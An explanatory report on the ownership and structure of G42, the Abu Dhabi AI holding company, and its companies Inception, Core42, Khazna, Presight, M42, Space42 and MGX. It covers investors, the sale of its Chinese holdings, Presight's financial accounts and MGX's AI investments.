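# G42's companies: Inception, Core42, Khazna, Presight, M42, Space42 and the MGX fund

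## How G42 was assembled and who owns it, 2018 to 2024

G42 (Group 42 Holding Ltd) is a holding company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its main business is owning shares in other companies, which work mostly on artificial intelligence and the infrastructure behind it. They run data centres, cloud services, hospitals and satellites, and analyse data for governments.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chairs G42's board. He is also the emirate's Deputy Ruler and the UAE's national security adviser. Peng Xiao is the group chief executive. He spent a decade at American technology companies, including the software maker MicroStrategy, according to G42. He later gave up US citizenship to become an Emirati, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, whose researchers met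 G42 executives in late 2024.

### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and affiliates

*Our Companies*, G42's public list, contains nine names. G42 calls such businesses its "portfolio companies" whatever share of them it owns, so readers can learn very little about ownership from the label alone. Three ordinary terms from company law and business are more useful.

A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning more than half of its voting shares. That majority normally lets the parent appoint the directors, even if outsiders own the rest. A parent with 60% of the shares can therefore settle most decisions alone, but it receives only 60% of any dividend.

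A joint venture is a company that two or more owners set up or run together under agreed terms. One example on G42's list is AIQ, which makes AI for the energy industry. G42 describes it as a joint venture between its company Presight and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. A joint venture can also be a subsidiary of one partner if that partner holds a controlling share.

An affiliate has a looser tie, such as a minority stake, a shared owner or a shared chairman, without control. The distinction matters in Abu Dhabi, where the same few people head many companies and state funds. When Sheikh Tahnoon chairs two companies, that connects them, but it doesn't mean one owns the other.

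### Building the group, 2018 to 2020

G42 began in Abu Dhabi in 2018, according to GlobalData's *Mubadala taking minority stake of G42*. Its research side grew out of the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence (IIAI), which later became the G42 company Inception. Most of the rest of G42 came from acquisitions.

In January 2020 G42 announced the purchase of Bayanat, a mapping firm that collects and sells geospatial data and later became half of the merger that formed Space42. CSIS cites reports that G42 also absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm that dissolved after a scandal in 2019. *Wired* linked DarkMatter to covert hacking and mass surveillance of journalists and activists. CSIS gives no purchase price or list of transferred assets, so the evidence for this deal is much weaker than for the announced acquisitions.

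The deal that gave G42 its physical infrastructure came in November 2020. Mubadala, a sovereign investment company that belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, handed over two technology businesses and became a shareholder in G42. One was Injazat, which provided IT services, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The other was Khazna, which leased data-centre space to organisations in the UAE. Mubadala had built up both over about a decade, G42 said in its announcement. (Injazat later went into the cloud company Core42, while Khazna kept its name and took on other investors.)

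Mubadala gave up direct ownership of Injazat and Khazna and took a minority stake in their parent, G42. It kept an indirect interest in both companies and gained one in everything else G42 owned. The deal had practical appeal for G42, which was already running Artemis, a supercomputer used for a national genome project, and selling AI services to hospitals, cities and energy companies. Jennifer Aguinaldo, an editor at the business publication MEED, told GlobalData that the move was "perhaps inevitable", because G42 needed the capacity the two firms could supply.

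Mubadala did not disclose the size of its stake in G42, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*, and G42 gave no price for Injazat or Khazna in its own announcement. Even a rough estimate of the stake is not possible without the combined value of the two businesses, the value of G42 as a whole, and confirmation that no cash changed hands alongside the shares.

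### The investors G42 names

The next investor was Silver Lake, an American private equity firm that invests in technology, which announced a "substantial investment" in G42 on 14 April 2021 (Silver Lake, 2021). Neither side disclosed the terms. The usual figure of about $800 million for a minority stake comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited by CSIS. Egon Durban, Silver Lake's co-chief executive, joined G42's board, which already included Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala.

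Microsoft followed with a $1.5 billion investment on 16 April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, took a board seat. Under the deal, G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies would together build digital infrastructure in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. Microsoft said it had developed the deal "in close consultation" with the UAE and US governments, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

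G42 also lists the Dalio Family Office, which manages the wealth of the American hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio, among its investors, but gives no date or amount for the investment. In July 2026 G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), which cited *The Wall Street Journal*.

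The percentages of G42 owned by Silver Lake, Microsoft and Mubadala are undisclosed. Silver Lake's and Microsoft's stakes can't be calculated from the amounts they invested alone, because neither published a valuation of G42 with its deal. An investment of $1.5 billion, for example, would buy 15% of a company worth $10 billion but 5% of one worth $30 billion.

Outsiders can see who sits on the board. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, an official notice from late 2025, lists seven people: Sheikh Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Smith, Durban, Xiao, the Abu Dhabi official Jassem Al Zaabi and the American lawyer Martin Edelman. Mubadala, Microsoft and Silver Lake thus each have one senior executive on the board. The Media Office calls Microsoft a minority shareholder, again without giving the size of its stake.

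### Sheikh Tahnoon's own holding

None of this shows who controls G42. In 2020, its executives told reporters that the company was privately owned but declined to name its owners, according to Zawya.

Journalists have since fairly consistently linked control of G42 to Sheikh Tahnoon. In March 2023, a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2023) described the company as "controlled by" him. In July 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) was more specific, identifying Royal Group, the sheikh's private investment firm, as G42's parent company. It also described Royal Group as the majority owner of International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed conglomerate in the UAE, which the sheikh chairs as well.

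Neither report gives a percentage or includes a shareholder register. The closest thing to documentary evidence is a filing in which IHC disclosed that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42. A spokesperson then told Bloomberg that the deal had been subject to regulatory and board approvals and had never gone through. If the filing described a real agreement, someone had a controlling stake to sell, which is consistent with Bloomberg's account of Royal Group as G42's parent. But Bloomberg did not name the seller, and a mistaken filing is weak evidence for anything more precise.

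Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements* for 2025 identifies Group 42 Holding Ltd as the analytics company's "parent company and controlling party". Group 42 Holding is a private company registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's financial free zone. The description of Presight's legal status lists no owner above G42.

ADGM collects the missing information but does not publish it. According to ADGM's *Beneficial Ownership and Control*, companies there must keep a record of anyone who holds at least 25% of the shares or votes, directly or through other companies, and of any individual who exercises control by other means. If Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42 in the way the press reports describe, his name should be in that record. Only designated staff of ADGM's Registration Authority have access, and they may disclose the contents only under certain legal provisions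 or with the company's consent.

According to Essaid (2026), in *IHC confirms Fount Trust as ultimate parent after ownership restructure*, IHC named Fount Trust as its ultimate parent in September 2026 and said that its beneficial ownership had not changed. IHC did not identify the person behind the trust. The announcement was about IHC, and applying it to G42 would be a guess.

Sheikh Tahnoon's chairmanship of G42 is official, and major news agencies report as fact that he controls the company. The size of his holding is undisclosed.

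### The sale of the Chinese holdings

Before Microsoft invested, G42 had to deal with its ties to China. In 2020 it was working with a Chinese state-owned drug company on a late-stage trial of a COVID-19 vaccine. Its data centres contained equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It could also invest in Chinese technology companies through 42XFund, usually called 42X. G42 launched this $10 billion fund in 2022 with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to EnterpriseAM, and had one of its subsidiaries manage it. By March 2023 the fund had bought a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at a price that valued the company at $220 billion. The stake was worth about $100 million, less than 0.05% of ByteDance.

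American officials worried more about where US technology might end up than about the money. Advanced AI chips can be used remotely, so a Chinese customer or partner could benefit from chips that never left Abu Dhabi. CSIS reports that prominent US national security officials criticized links between G42's portfolio companies and Chinese military and intelligence firms, as well as Xiao's own past affiliations. G42 also faced allegations over a phone app identified as spyware, and claims that the company could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government. After *The New York Times* published allegations about G42's Chinese connections, a leading US lawmaker urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions.

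G42 denied the newspaper's report. It said it had "pursued a commercial strategy since 2022" of aligning with American partners and not engaging with Chinese companies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. The ByteDance purchase is hard to reconcile with that statement, because Malay Mail placed it in the months before March 2023, after G42 says the strategy began. G42 might answer that a small shareholding isn't a business partnership, and one of its senior representatives told the CSIS researchers that its Chinese stakes were passive investments.

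In 2023, G42 reached a confidential agreement with the Biden administration to move away from China, Bloomberg reported. A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance and in two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, that November. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said in December. By February 2024, 42X had told the *Financial Times* that it had sold all its Chinese investments.

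G42 also scrapped Chinese hardware that it valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of it had already lost value through age. Microsoft officials gave some outside support to the company's account, telling CSIS that their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers strip out Huawei equipment, but Microsoft was an interested party.

In July 2024 BNN Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that an Abu Dhabi investment firm called Lunate had taken over the management of 42X. Bloomberg described the fund as still having stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, although 42X had said five months earlier that all its Chinese holdings were gone. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, also oversaw Lunate, a unit of IHC, so on this account he still had oversight of the Chinese assets after G42 had stepped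 away from them.

Bloomberg reported a change of manager for 42X. CSIS, citing Bloomberg, makes the stronger claim that the divested holdings themselves passed to Lunate. A fund manager invests a fund's money, but the manager's owner need not own the fund's assets. Who owned 42X's assets before and after the change is not public. Lunate declined to comment, 42X did not respond, and G42 referred questions to 42X.

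Bloomberg also could not establish exactly what G42 had promised Washington it would do with its Chinese assets, so it is unclear whether the handover broke the agreement or only disappointed the people who had negotiated it. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate fully from China. CSIS shared some of that doubt, partly because Beijing had not publicly complained about the stripped hardware, although it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps. CSIS also pointed to a Lunate fund that holds Chinese technology shares. That is weaker evidence, since an exchange-traded fund of Chinese shares is a standard product and need not be connected to G42's old portfolio. Despite these doubts, the US government had reportedly approved exports of advanced Nvidia processors to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE by late 2024.

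### The six main companies and MGX

By the end of 2024 the group had roughly its present shape, with MGX, an AI investment firm, alongside it. G42's ties to these companies vary. Presight's accounts clearly show that it is a subsidiary. Khazna is also a subsidiary. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* (2025) lists G42 as majority shareholder and the two investors as minority holders. It is less clear whether Space42 counts as a subsidiary. G42 is its largest shareholder but owns less than half, and Mubadala is the second largest, according to Simply Wall St's *Space42 PLC*, a financial data page and so a weaker source than a company filing. The National (2026) reported that MGX dates from 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman.

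| Company | What it does | Tie to G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Develops AI products for particular industries and for general use | Subsidiary; G42 names no outside owner |
| Core42 | Provides cloud services and AI infrastructure to governments and businesses | Subsidiary; G42 names no outside owner |
| Khazna | Builds and runs data centres | Subsidiary with outside minority shareholders |
| Presight | Analyses large bodies of data for public and private clients | Subsidiary with shares on the Abu Dhabi Securities Exchange (ADX) |
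| M42 | Runs hospitals, clinics and diagnostic services | Joint venture, formed from health businesses of G42 and Mubadala |
| Space42 | Operates satellites and analyses geospatial data | Affiliate, judging by shares alone; also on the ADX |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies, chips and infrastructure | Affiliate; G42 is a founding partner and the two share a chairman |

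## Presight, M42 and Space42: companies shared with other owners, 2022 to 2026

M42 has two owners, G42 and Mubadala, but the balance between them is unconfirmed. Presight and Space42 trade on Abu Dhabi's stock exchange, the ADX, so they also have outside investors. G42 has a secure majority of Presight but not of Space42.

### M42

On 6 October 2022 G42 and Mubadala announced they would merge their healthcare businesses, according to M42's *Mubadala Health and G42 Healthcare Join Forces to Create New Entity* (2022). Mubadala contributed Mubadala Health, a network of healthcare facilities dating from 2006, and G42 contributed G42 Healthcare, a medical technology company it founded in 2018. The merged company launched as M42 in April 2023, according to Al Bawaba's *G42 and Mubadala Announce the Launch of M42* (2023).

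M42 mainly treats and tests patients. It also offers genomics (the study of a person's whole set of genes) and biobanks, which store biological samples for research. Its genomics work includes the Emirati Genome Program, which aims at earlier diagnosis and at treatments suited to local genetic profiles. By November 2025 M42 had more than 480 facilities in 26 countries, according to a press release from the software company Oracle. In October 2026 it announced plans for another in Bahrain under the Mubadala Health name, according to TradeArabia's *M42 to set up new multidisciplinary healthcare facility in Bahrain*.

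M42's owners appear not to have changed. M42 (2025) named Mubadala and G42 as its shareholders in a mid-2025 brochure, and M42 (2026) named the same two in early 2026. The percentage each holds is unconfirmed. Mubadala's accounts and bond prospectuses are the most likely places to find it.

M42 is a joint venture in every case, but what "a G42 company" means here depends on that number. If G42 has more than half of the votes, M42 is its subsidiary. If Mubadala has more than half, M42 is a state-controlled company in which G42 is the junior partner. If the votes are split equally, neither could normally outvote the other.

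Mubadala also owns part of G42, so its interest in M42 is larger than its direct stake. An owner's economic share of a company held through other companies is called a look-through share, and is calculated by multiplying the stakes along the chain. In a hypothetical example, if Mubadala and G42 each owned half of M42 and Mubadala owned 10% of G42, Mubadala would have 50% of M42 directly and another 5% through G42 (0.10 × 0.50), or 55% in all. The same overlap exists in MGX, the two partners' AI investment firm.

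In a recent deal, M42 agreed with the investor Olive Rock Partners to take over the remaining 26.67% of UEMS, a hospital business that M42 already controlled. M42 also receives cash, and in exchange Olive Rock gets full ownership of a fertility clinic and a women's health business. The deal does not change who owns M42.

M42 isn't listed, so it has no duty to send regular accounts to public investors. Its annual revenue and profit are unconfirmed.

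### Presight and its listing

Presight builds software that analyses large amounts of data, and installs and supports it for clients. Its main platform is TAQ. Its customers are mainly government bodies, and much of its work is custom-made. At the end of 2025 the company had 789 employees.

The company dates from December 2022 and joined the ADX on 27 March 2023. Its ownership on that day can be worked out from the share counts in Presight's *Review report and condensed consolidated interim financial information* for the first half of 2026:

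| Holder at the listing | Shares (millions) | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shareholder, evidently G42 | 4,206.5 | 75.0% |
| A sister company under common control | 42.5 | 0.8% |
| Investors in the public offer | 1,359.7 | 24.2% |

The offer raised $496 million, according to Varghese (2025) in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 to sell $100 million stake in Presight AI*. That is about AED 1.34 a share, at about 3.67 UAE dirhams (AED) to the US dollar. Presight sold new shares, so the money went to Presight, not G42.

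Investors asked for 136 times as many Presight shares as were on offer, according to TRENDS's *Presight net profit $155m*. The figure excludes the cornerstone investor, a large buyer that committed to its purchase before the offer opened. Its name is unconfirmed. Such ratios are a poor guide to how much investors wanted to invest, because buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want.

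In September 2025 G42 sold 118 million of its Presight shares, about 2% of the company, at AED 3.12 each (G42, 2025). It used an accelerated bookbuild, in which banks collect orders from large investors quickly, often overnight. The price was 10% below the last market close but more than twice the listing price. This time the proceeds, about AED 370 million ($100 million), went to G42.

The sale cut G42's stake from 70.5% to about 68.5%. G42 said it wanted more international investors in Presight and a larger free float, the portion of a company's shares that outsiders can trade. Presight was then preparing to join the FTSE Emerging Market Index, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. G42 kept control of Presight and could sell another 18% of the company without losing its majority.

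G42 also promised not to sell more shares for 180 days, a period that ended in early March 2026. The 68.5% figure dates from September 2025, and G42 may have sold shares since. Presight still named G42 as its controlling party in its accounts for 30 June 2026, so any sales by then had not ended G42's control.

Presight's revenue grew 36.9% in 2025, to AED 3.03 billion (about $825 million). Part of the growth came from AIQ, the energy-software company Presight bought in June 2024, whose revenue was included for a full year for the first time. Revenue from abroad more than doubled to AED 1.17 billion, or 38.5% of the total, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight reports 36.9% revenue growth for 2025*.

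Profit after tax rose much more slowly, by 8.6% to AED 665.5 million, because direct costs rose by 48%. Of that profit, AED 82.6 million belonged to outside owners of Presight's subsidiaries and AED 582.9 million to Presight's own shareholders. A 68.5% stake in Presight corresponds to about AED 399 million of the shareholders' profit, so G42 controls the whole business but has an economic claim on about 60% of its profit.

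Cash flow is the weaker part of Presight's accounts. Operations generated AED 218 million in cash in 2025, down from AED 1.15 billion in 2024, and used AED 94 million in the first half of 2026. Much of the shortfall comes from work that Presight has counted as revenue but not yet billed, which rose from AED 1.16 billion at the end of 2024 to AED 2.22 billion in June 2026. Presight has AED 2 billion in the bank, so this is no immediate danger, but its profits depend more than before on customers accepting and paying for work already done.

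Presight's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose by 23.6% to $590 million, and its profit after tax rose by 23.5%, according to TradeArabia's *Presight 9M profit after tax 23.5%, revenue up 23.6% to $590m*.

### AIQ: a smaller share and more control

G42 and the oil company ADNOC set up AIQ in 2020, with ADNOC owning 60% and G42 owning 40%. In 2024 they brought in Presight as majority owner, on terms described in JPT's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ*.

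ADNOC gave up 11% of AIQ in return for 4% of Presight from G42. Presight then paid AED 1.29 billion in cash for 51% of AIQ, with effect from 7 June 2024. Presight does not name the seller in its note on the purchase, but it was probably G42, since G42's original 40% and the 11% from ADNOC add up to 51%.

The look-through shares below use G42's 68.5% of Presight and assume that ADNOC has kept its 4%.

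| Owner | Share of AIQ before the deal | Look-through share at September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 40% | 0.685 × 51% = 34.9% |
| ADNOC | 60% | 49% + (0.04 × 51%) = 51.0% |
| Presight's other shareholders | none | 0.275 × 51% = 14.0% |

If AIQ paid out AED 100 million, G42's economic share would have been AED 40 million before the 2024 deal and would be about AED 35 million now. Most of the drop came from the deal itself, and about one percentage point came from the sale of Presight shares in 2025. G42 was a minority partner in AIQ in 2020, but it now has control because it holds most of the votes in Presight, which holds most of the votes in AIQ.

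ADNOC, by contrast, lost its majority of the votes in AIQ but still has a claim on about 51% of the profits, counting its small stake in Presight. AIQ is therefore both a joint venture and a subsidiary of Presight.

ADNOC has influence beyond its votes through its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who was to become chairman of AIQ under the deal. By the time Presight published its 2025 accounts, he was also chairman of Presight, although ADNOC had received only 4% of that company. His appointment leaves control with G42, but the head of ADNOC, AIQ's minority owner, chairs the company that controls AIQ.

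Presight's outside shareholders had good reason to examine the price. The AED 1.29 billion was about 70% of what Presight had raised in its listing, and if G42 was the seller, the money went to the company that controlled Presight. About 82% of the price was goodwill, the part that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. The deal needed the approval of Presight's shareholders.

AIQ's early results support the price. It added AED 187 million to Presight's 2024 profit in less than seven months. At that rate, Presight paid roughly eight times AIQ's annual profit, which is not expensive for a growing software company.

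Presight has to test every year whether AIQ is still worth what it paid. It forecasts AIQ's future cash and discounts it, because money that arrives later is worth less today. For 2025 Presight lowered the discount rate from 25.7% to 15.7%, which makes the test easier to pass. A payment of AED 100 due in five years is worth about AED 32 today at the higher rate and AED 48 at the lower one. Presight also assumed that AIQ's revenue would grow by an average of 22% a year. It reported that no reasonably possible change in its assumptions would force it to write down the goodwill.

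### Space42

Space42 came out of the 2024 merger of Bayanat, the mapping firm that G42 had bought in 2020, with the satellite operator Yahsat. It runs satellites and uses AI to analyse images and other data about places on Earth.

Yahsat's shareholders exchanged their shares for new shares in Bayanat. Such an exchange reduces an existing owner's percentage even if that owner sells nothing. If G42 held *g* of Bayanat's *b* shares before the merger, and Bayanat issued *r* new shares for each of Yahsat's *y* shares, G42's stake fell from *g* ÷ *b* to *g* ÷ (*b* + *ry*). A higher exchange ratio (*r*) reduces the stake more. In an invented example, an owner has 60 of 100 shares, or 60%. If the company issues 80 new shares to the other side, the owner has 60 of 180, or a third, and loses its majority.

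G42 was Space42's largest shareholder after the merger but held less than half of the shares, according to Simply Wall St. The exact stakes and the exchange ratio would have to come from the merger documents and Space42's stock exchange filings.

The evidence supports calling G42 the largest shareholder in Space42, but not its controller. A company can control another with less than half of the votes, usually when the remaining shares are spread among many small investors who rarely vote together. The case for control is weaker at Space42 because Mubadala, the second-largest shareholder, has the means to organise opposition. Mubadala is also a shareholder in G42, so the two may well agree on most things, but that would give them shared influence. To control Space42 alone, G42 would need something more, such as a right to appoint most of the directors.

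### What a listing makes public

Outsiders can learn much more about Presight than about M42 because Presight is listed. Even the split of M42's shares between its two owners is hard to establish. Presight publishes audited annual accounts and shorter interim accounts, which its auditor reviews less thoroughly. It lists its subsidiaries and its percentage stake in each. It also names its directors, reports the total pay of its senior managers (AED 23.8 million for nine people in 2025) and describes its risk controls. Share sales by major owners also become news, as G42's did in September 2025.

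Presight also has to report its dealings with related parties, including its parent, its sister companies, its directors and businesses that they control or strongly influence. Investors need this information because related companies can move profit from one to another by agreeing on prices that unconnected companies would not. Presight said its management approves the prices and that the parties trade at "mutually agreed rates".

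In 2025 Presight earned AED 2.34 billion, or 77% of its revenue, from related parties. Its revenue from inside the UAE was only about AED 1.86 billion, so at least AED 470 million of its international revenue must also have come from related parties, if Presight drew up both figures on the same basis. A sister company might, for example, have held the contract with a foreign client and paid Presight to do the work. Presight's growth abroad may therefore depend more on G42 and the Abu Dhabi state than it appears from the headline figure.

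Presight also paid related parties AED 494 million for subcontracted work and project supplies in 2025, about a quarter of its direct costs. It has relied on a sister company to employ staff on its behalf, which cost AED 379 million in 2024 and AED 74 million in 2025.

Although Presight is a listed company, it does not have to itemise its business with bodies that the Abu Dhabi government owns. A state-owned entity holds part of G42, which is consistent with Mubadala's known stake, so Presight can use an exemption in the accounting rules for companies with government ties. Its accounts show the 77% but not how much of it came from state bodies and how much from other G42 companies.

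Related parties' share of Presight's revenue has since fallen from 87% in the first half of 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026. Total revenue rose by 29% over the same period, so growth in sales to unrelated customers more than made up for the fall in sales to related parties. But if some contracts merely moved from a sister company to Presight, the final customers may have changed less than the percentages did.

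## MGX: the investment firm founded with Mubadala, 2024 to 2026

MGX buys stakes in AI companies, chip makers and data-centre operators, many of them abroad, and does not run hospitals or satellites as some G42 companies do. It now invests partly with outside investors' money. G42 helped to found MGX but does not necessarily own what MGX invests in.

### The founding and the board

On 11 March 2024 the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, an Abu Dhabi government body set up seven weeks earlier, announced the creation of MGX. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) dates the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT.

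Mubadala and G42 were to be "foundational partners in the creation of the new company", according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The announcement includes no sum of money, shareholding or promise of later funding. A fuller version, in TRENDS MENA's *Abu Dhabi launches technology investment company MGX*, lists three areas for investment: AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and AI models and applications. It also says MGX would "build on Abu Dhabi's existing investments" in these areas, which leaves open whether the founders put in cash, companies they already owned, or both.

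The board is better documented. The table lists the directors named in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting* and adds their posts at G42 and Mubadala.

| Director | Role at MGX | Posts at G42 and Mubadala |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chairman | Chairman of G42 |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Vice chairman | Head of Mubadala; director of G42 |
| Peng Xiao | Director | Group chief executive and director of G42 |
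| Jassem Al Zaabi | Director | Director of G42 |
| Martin Edelman | Director | Director of G42 |
| Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi | Chief executive | Former head of Mubadala's direct investments |

Everyone here except Al Idrissi also sits on G42's board, where the only other directors are Smith of Microsoft and Durban of Silver Lake. (The lists come from different meetings, and either board may have changed since.)

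The people who run G42 have a great deal of influence over MGX, but that doesn't make MGX a subsidiary. Al Mubarak's main job is at Mubadala, and Al Idrissi came from there too, as Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi's MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities* notes. Which founder has the right to appoint which directors is undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell from the list of names which founder would prevail in a disagreement.

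### Who owns the manager

The best evidence on ownership should be the Form ADV that MGX Fund Management Limited, which manages MGX's funds, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2025. Investment advisers use this form to name their owners and give each owner's stake as a percentage range. MGX's adviser number is 334247.

The following account of the ownership chain is second-hand. It comes from Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a page on an anonymous website that mixes details from filings with much speculation. Altss' *MGX*, a commercial database entry, confirms that an SEC record exists under that number but does not describe the owners.

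Ithildin describes two branches that meet in a company called MGX Group Holding 1:

| Branch | Chain of owners, from the top | Reported share of MGX Group Holding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Government of Abu Dhabi → Mubadala → Mamoura Diversified Global Holding → MIC Industrial Investment 2 | 50% but less than 75% |
| G42 | Group 42 Holding → GX Investments | 50% but less than 75% |

MGX Group Holding 1 in turn owns 75% or more of MGX Fund Management Limited.

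Two shareholders can both be in that band only if each has exactly half, because a larger stake for one would put the other in a lower band. On these figures, G42 is an equal partner in MGX, not its majority owner.

But a list further down the same Ithildin page puts Mubadala at 75% or more "at each level" of its branch. That can't be right if G42's branch has at least half, because the two would add up to at least 125%. Either the list is wrong, which seems more likely, or G42's band is wrong and G42 has at most a quarter, but G42 has no majority in either case.

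Form ADV covers holdings in any class of voting shares, so if MGX Group Holding 1 has several classes, each founder could hold more than half of a different one. The ownership bands would then be weak evidence of who controls the company. Only the filing and the company's constitution could settle this.

Even an exact half of MGX Group Holding 1 could leave G42 with much less than half of the manager. Ithildin puts Group 42 Holding's share of GX Investments at 75% or more, so the look-through share has a wide range:

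- at the lowest, 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 28%
- at the highest, 1.00 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 50%

Other owners may hold the remainder at each step. MGX asked the SEC to keep some further ownership information confidential, according to Ithildin.

### State-owned, state-backed or private

Sources describe MGX differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it "state-owned", while Dina's *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (2026) calls it "state-backed". The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* calls it "a private investment firm". The government's notice, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*, calls it "a UAE national company".

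The evidence best supports calling MGX "state-backed". A government council announced the firm, the state investor Mubadala co-founded it, and Mubadala's chief executive is MGX's vice chairman. These facts don't depend on the second-hand account of MGX's ownership chain.

The evidence does not establish that MGX is "state-owned". If its founders, Mubadala and G42, own half each, the state has a veto through Mubadala but not a majority of the votes. G42's half is under Sheikh Tahnoon's control, if the press reports are right. The case for "state-owned" is a little stronger for economic shares than for votes because, as at M42, Mubadala's stake in G42 adds to its direct share and could entitle it to more than half of the profit.

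MGX is "private" only in the sense that its shares don't trade on an exchange. It is not independent of the government. The term "national company" doesn't describe a type of ownership.

The distinction is harder to draw in Abu Dhabi than in most places because the chairman of both G42 and MGX is also a senior official. The Star's *MGX co-invests with Silver Lake in Altera acquisition* (2025) groups the sovereign wealth funds and the companies he steers into a single $1.5 trillion "business empire".

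### Fund I

MGX Fund Management Limited chooses the investments, but the money belongs to separate legal entities. The public register of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, lists two limited partnerships, *MGX Fund ILP* and *MGX I CO-INVESTMENT LP*. Both were set up on the same day in May 2024 and have MGX Fund Management Limited as their manager.

In a limited partnership the investors supply most of the money and receive most of the gains, but they leave the decisions to a general partner and the manager it works with. The manager's owners earn fees and often a share of the profits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a manager charged 1% a year on a $49 billion fund. Its income would be $490 million, and an owner with half of the manager would have a claim on $245 million a year, before costs. Half of the fund itself would be worth about $24.5 billion. G42's stake in the manager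 is a claim of the smaller kind. (G42 may also have invested in the fund directly, but no such sum is public.)

MGX closed Fund I to new money at the start of July 2026 with $49 billion, above its $45 billion target. Reuters had earlier reported in Business Recorder, citing Bloomberg, that MGX was considering raising up to $25 billion from third parties, with Mubadala and G42 remaining the main backers. Abu Dhabi had not relied on outside investors in this way before, according to Dina (2026) in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*.

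MGX has not named the investors, but describes them as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, adds that they include regional sovereign wealth funds. There is no disclosed breakdown of how much came from Mubadala and G42 and how much from outsiders, so it is unclear whether the founders are still the main backers. Ithildin reports that every investor in MGX's funds was a non-US person in the July 2025 filing. If that is right, any American investors joined in the following year.

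Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* describes the $49 billion as investor commitments, which are promises to pay when the manager asks for the money. Fund I had made 14 investments by the time it closed, but MGX has not published how much of the $49 billion those investments used.

In September 2026 the free zone reported more than $100 billion in AI-focused capital, about half of it from MGX's fund. The announcement describes the sum as "deployed" in one place and "held" in another, so it is again unclear how much has been spent.

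### The holdings

MGX's best-known investments are in three competing AI developers. It co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, at a $380 billion valuation, and joined a $65 billion round at a $965 billion valuation a few months later. It bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). It took part in a $20 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX.

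Investors often avoid backing direct rivals, because a shareholder may see plans that would be useful to a competitor. MGX's investment chief defends investing in all three companies by arguing that OpenAI is strong with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. Those strengths overlap somewhat, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete for many of the same business customers. A simpler justification would be that nobody knows which developer will earn the most, so an investor with enough money invests in all of them.

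The strategy had produced an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on MGX's Anthropic stake at the 19 November closing price of $97.17, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. That equals about 40% of the total investors had committed to Fund I. Neither G42 nor MGX's owners as a group would receive the full gain, because most of the profit on whatever part of the stake belongs to Fund I should go to the fund's investors.

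Much of the remaining money has gone into the physical side of AI:

- **Aligned Data Centers.** MGX and its partners, including the American asset manager BlackRock, bought this US operator in a deal worth about $40 billion and then committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX was to be the largest shareholder, according to Kruppa and Gardizy, in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers*.
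- **Campus AI.** This French venture with the state bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity. Mistral will have priority access.
- **Altera.** MGX invested in this chip business alongside Silver Lake, which had bought 51% of it from Intel at a valuation of $8.75 billion.

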